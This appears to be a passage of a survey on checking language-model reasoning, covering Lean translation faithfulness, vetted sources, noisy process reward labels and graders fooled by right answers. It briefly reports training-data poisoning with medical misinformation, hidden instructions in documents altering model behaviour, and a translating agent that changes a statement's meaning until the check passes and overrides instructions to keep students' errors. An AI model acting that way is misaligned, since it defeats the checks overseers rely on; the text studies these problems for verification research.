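The researchers then fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 traces, many of which contained a rejected step followed by its correction. These models learned to mark and rewrite bad steps without the solver. Llama's accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 56.8% with the solver, but fewer of its steps passed verification. Without the solver, the model again checks its own steps, and it has mainly learned to recognise the kinds of error in the training traces.

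### Errors in the translation

A solver checks only the translation of a step, so a mistranslation can make a wrong step pass. The same problem affects proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check every detail of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is almost certainly valid, but the theorem it proves may not be the one the author meant.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A GPT-5.2 agent that could use Lean's error messages produced well-formed translations for 87.2% of the statements. Two judges, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted translations as faithful to the original for only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 well-formed translations the judges rejected were wrong.

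According to one textbook, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This is true when all the matrices have inverses, as the textbook assumes. The agent's translation left out that assumption, and Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

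The error messages helped the agent write valid Lean more than they helped it preserve the meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and the judges accepted 45 as faithful. With error messages, it produced 203, and they accepted 127, so the number of unfaithful translations rose from 9 to 76. In this setup, the model revises its translation until it passes the check, and it can pass by changing what the statement means.

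Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) found in *LeanSide* that translating students' proofs into Lean can hide the errors a check is meant to find. Experts reviewed their system's translations of 1,038 correct steps and 117 wrong ones. The translation was unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and 19% of the wrong ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. Lean couldn't process the faulty formula, and the translating model repaired it despite instructions to keep the student's meaning.

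Translation errors were therefore much more common where the reasoning was wrong. Even if every unfaithful translation of a wrong step had passed, only about 20% of wrong steps would have got through, so Lean was still informative. That 20% includes one step that the system mistook for an assumption and never checked. Lean also rejected 4% of the correct steps that were faithfully translated. Such rejections add up over a whole proof, and the system reported errors in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs.

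Readers can catch some mistranslations if the system shows them its interpretation of each step. Students in the study recognised 83% of the mistranslations when researchers asked them about each step. When they weren't asked, they sometimes missed mistranslated steps that the system had marked as correct.

A second model can also compare the translation with the original. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores several aspects of each Lean statement separately, including the direction of implications and whether assumptions and conclusions keep their roles. But this check again relies on a language model. Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement between their two judges is not independent confirmation, because different models make correlated errors.

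Translation into Lean is improving quickly. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the textbook statements, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements. A closer review using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found that only 4 of the 54 rejections were translation errors, and most of the others were GPT-5.2's mistakes. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and both models may have seen these textbooks in training. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

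As translations improve, a judge's rejections become less reliable. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%.

### False premises and vetted sources

Even a perfect translation leaves a larger problem, because a valid step can start from a false premise. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A solver would confirm that, under this law, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, when the real force falls to a quarter.

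Errors in the training data can affect LogicTrack when a step relies on background knowledge. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to be lenient and object only to direct conflicts with the facts in the question, so a misconception that the question doesn't mention could easily pass. The problem mostly affects questions about the world, because the premises of a logic puzzle are true by definition.

Checking a premise about the world requires a source that doesn't repeat the same mistake. Searching the open web may not help. If 60% of the pages on a question repeat a misconception, reading more pages and following the majority makes the wrong answer more likely. The same happens with majority voting over a model's own samples when most of them are wrong.

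Vetted sources can still help catch errors from training data if experts have checked those sources against something other than popular text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful responses increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The researchers then compared the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This comparison caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The graph was not built from the poisoned text, so the comparison could reveal errors that the model had learned.

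The second figure depends on how common harmful responses were in the test. If half the test responses were harmful, the graph wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound ones. If harmful responses are rarer in actual use, a larger share of its warnings will be false alarms.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking medical output against biomedical knowledge bases, but adds that retrieval alone is not enough. Instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note can change the model's behaviour when it reads the document, so a system also needs to track where each document came from.

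If no single source is authoritative, a small set of questions with verified answers can show which sources to trust. Suppose one website is right on 190 of 200 such questions and several others are right on 120 each. If each question has two possible answers and the sites' errors are independent, the formula for weighting models in a vote gives the first site a weight of 2.94 and each of the others 0.41, so the first site outvotes seven of the others combined. Sites that copy from one another should count as one. A site that is right 95% of the time may still repeat a particular misconception, and the 200 questions will reveal this only if one of them covers it.

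A small vetted set can also help clean a larger one when the errors are concentrated in certain types of question. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 reference answers involve unit conversions, and 60% of those and 2% of the rest are wrong, there are 780 errors. An expert who checks 50 conversions will find about 30 wrong answers. Removing all the conversion questions then leaves 180 errors. Errors scattered at random are harder to find this way, but they do less damage. A misconception about a single fact is the hardest to catch, because a small sample will probably miss it.

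A few correct answers can also improve a model's general behaviour, as in the experiments by Shafayat and Joshi and their colleagues. But those answers cannot correct an unrelated fact that the model has learned wrongly.

### Verifiers trained on noisy labels

When neither a program nor a reference source can judge a step, developers often train a verifier, called a process reward model, to estimate whether each step of a trace is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the same name for a model that estimates the chance that a partial trace will lead to the right answer. That chance can be high after a wrong step if the model writing the trace usually corrects itself, and low after a right step if the rest of the problem is hard.

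Many training sets confuse the two because human labels are expensive. Instead of using human labels, developers usually have a model continue the trace several times from each step and compare the final answers with a reference. In a common version, a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the reference answer. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution then needs 80 continuations.

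Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces one kind of labeling error but increases the other. A step is labeled "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds. Suppose a model recovers from a certain wrong step 20% of the time. The chance that this step is labeled "correct" is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, with eight continuations and 99.9% with 32. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed. The chance that this step is labeled "wrong" is 66% with eight continuations and 19% with 32.

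*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human ones for steps from PRM800K, a collection of model-written maths solutions. The two agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. The researchers then used another model to look for successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step, and stopped counting these as evidence that the step was right. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

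Next, they trained a verifier on the corrected labels. Wherever its score differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score, and then they trained the verifier again. The table shows the results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. F1 combines the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without them. The last column shows the percentage of maths problems answered correctly when the verifier chooses among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

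| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing self-corrected continuations | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After revising labels with its own scores | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The labels greatly affected how well the verifier found errors. But when choosing solutions, even the best verifier only matched a majority vote among the same eight solutions, which scored 75.8%. The verifier trained on the original labels did worse than a single greedy solution, at 72.7%.

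In one example, a solution treated 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The first verifier scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one scored it 35.8. Checking the step with a calculator would have exposed the error.

Ding and colleagues first measure how often the labelling model solves each question by itself. They found that it mislabelled correct steps as wrong mainly on questions it rarely solved, so they concentrated on questions it usually got right. They also divide the success rate of the model's continuations from each step by its success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1. If the model solves a question 50% of the time and 40% of its continuations from a step succeed, the step gets a label of 0.8. These changes raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters could produce the labels with 6% of the usual computation.

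Both methods work best when the labelling errors vary. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a simple case in which each label is flipped at random with probability $\eta$ below one half. If a step is correct with probability $q$, its average label is then

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,q$$

This still increases with $q$, so a verifier with enough data can rank the steps correctly, although the differences between them shrink. A consistent labelling error doesn't average out. If one type of wrong step nearly always has the label "correct", the verifier learns to approve it. When the verifier then revises the labels, it keeps those errors and may overwrite the few correct labels.

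All these labels also depend on the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the labels favour the steps that lead to it, as rewards based on a reference do. A verifier can therefore learn a shared error in the references even if it is never trained on the uncurated data itself.

### Right answers hide bad reasoning

Verifiers and other graders also miss more reasoning errors when the final answer is right. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) gave 400 solutions from PRM800K, all with a reasoning error, to Gemini 3 Flash. It missed the error in 17% of the solutions with a right answer and 6.5% of those with a wrong one.

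Most of their study concerns explanations by real students. For example, a student asked for (−8) − (−5) might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Among 20,964 responses, experts found 343 with a right answer and a misconception. Two questions accounted for 71% of these because a common mistake happened to give the right answer with their numbers.

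Gemini caught 84% of the 61 such responses in the test set. T5, a small model trained on this task, caught 57%. But T5 identified nearly all the misconceptions behind wrong answers, so it had apparently learned to check the answer more than the reasoning. Letting Gemini reason for longer slightly lowered its overall score.

Responses with a right answer and a misconception are rare, so even a good grader can raise more false alarms than correct flags. In 1,000 responses with the same mix as the data, about 16 would be of this kind. Gemini would find about 13 of them and raise more than 50 false alarms.

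Imran and Bulathwela recommend choosing numbers for which known mistakes lead to a wrong answer. The same idea could help check a model's reasoning if a program applies the rule in a trace to several other sets of numbers. A false rule will usually give a wrong result for at least one set, and the check doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of the steps.

### Matching the check to the question

The best check depends on what could be wrong and what is available outside the model for comparison. The table gives a reasonable first choice for four kinds of question.

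| Kind of question | Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A calculator for arithmetic, a proof assistant for proofs | Almost nothing for arithmetic; for proofs, translation, a comparison with the original and some false rejections | A calculation that doesn't fit the question, or a mistranslated step |
| Code | Running tests | Writing tests from the specification or from known results | Cases without a test, and misunderstandings repeated in the tests |
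| Medicine | A curated knowledge base, then a clinician | Expert time to maintain the base and review false alarms | New findings and claims that the base doesn't cover |
| Everyday facts | Primary sources or reference works with a known record | Selecting sources and accepting that some questions remain unanswered | Errors that the sources share |

Solvers are most useful when a question supplies its own premises, as questions about contracts and tax rules often do. LogicTrack calls a model once to translate each step and at least once more to judge its premises, so a ten-step trace takes at least 20 extra calls before any rewriting. Trained verifiers take little compute to run, but their labels are expensive, so they are best kept for steps that no program or source can check.

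Many questions need more than one check. Suppose a model calculates a medicine dose for a 20 kg child. It recalls a dose of 15 mg per kilogram and gets 300 mg. A calculator confirms the multiplication, and a solver confirms that the conclusion follows. If the correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram, the child should get 200 mg, and only checking against the vetted medical source will catch the error.
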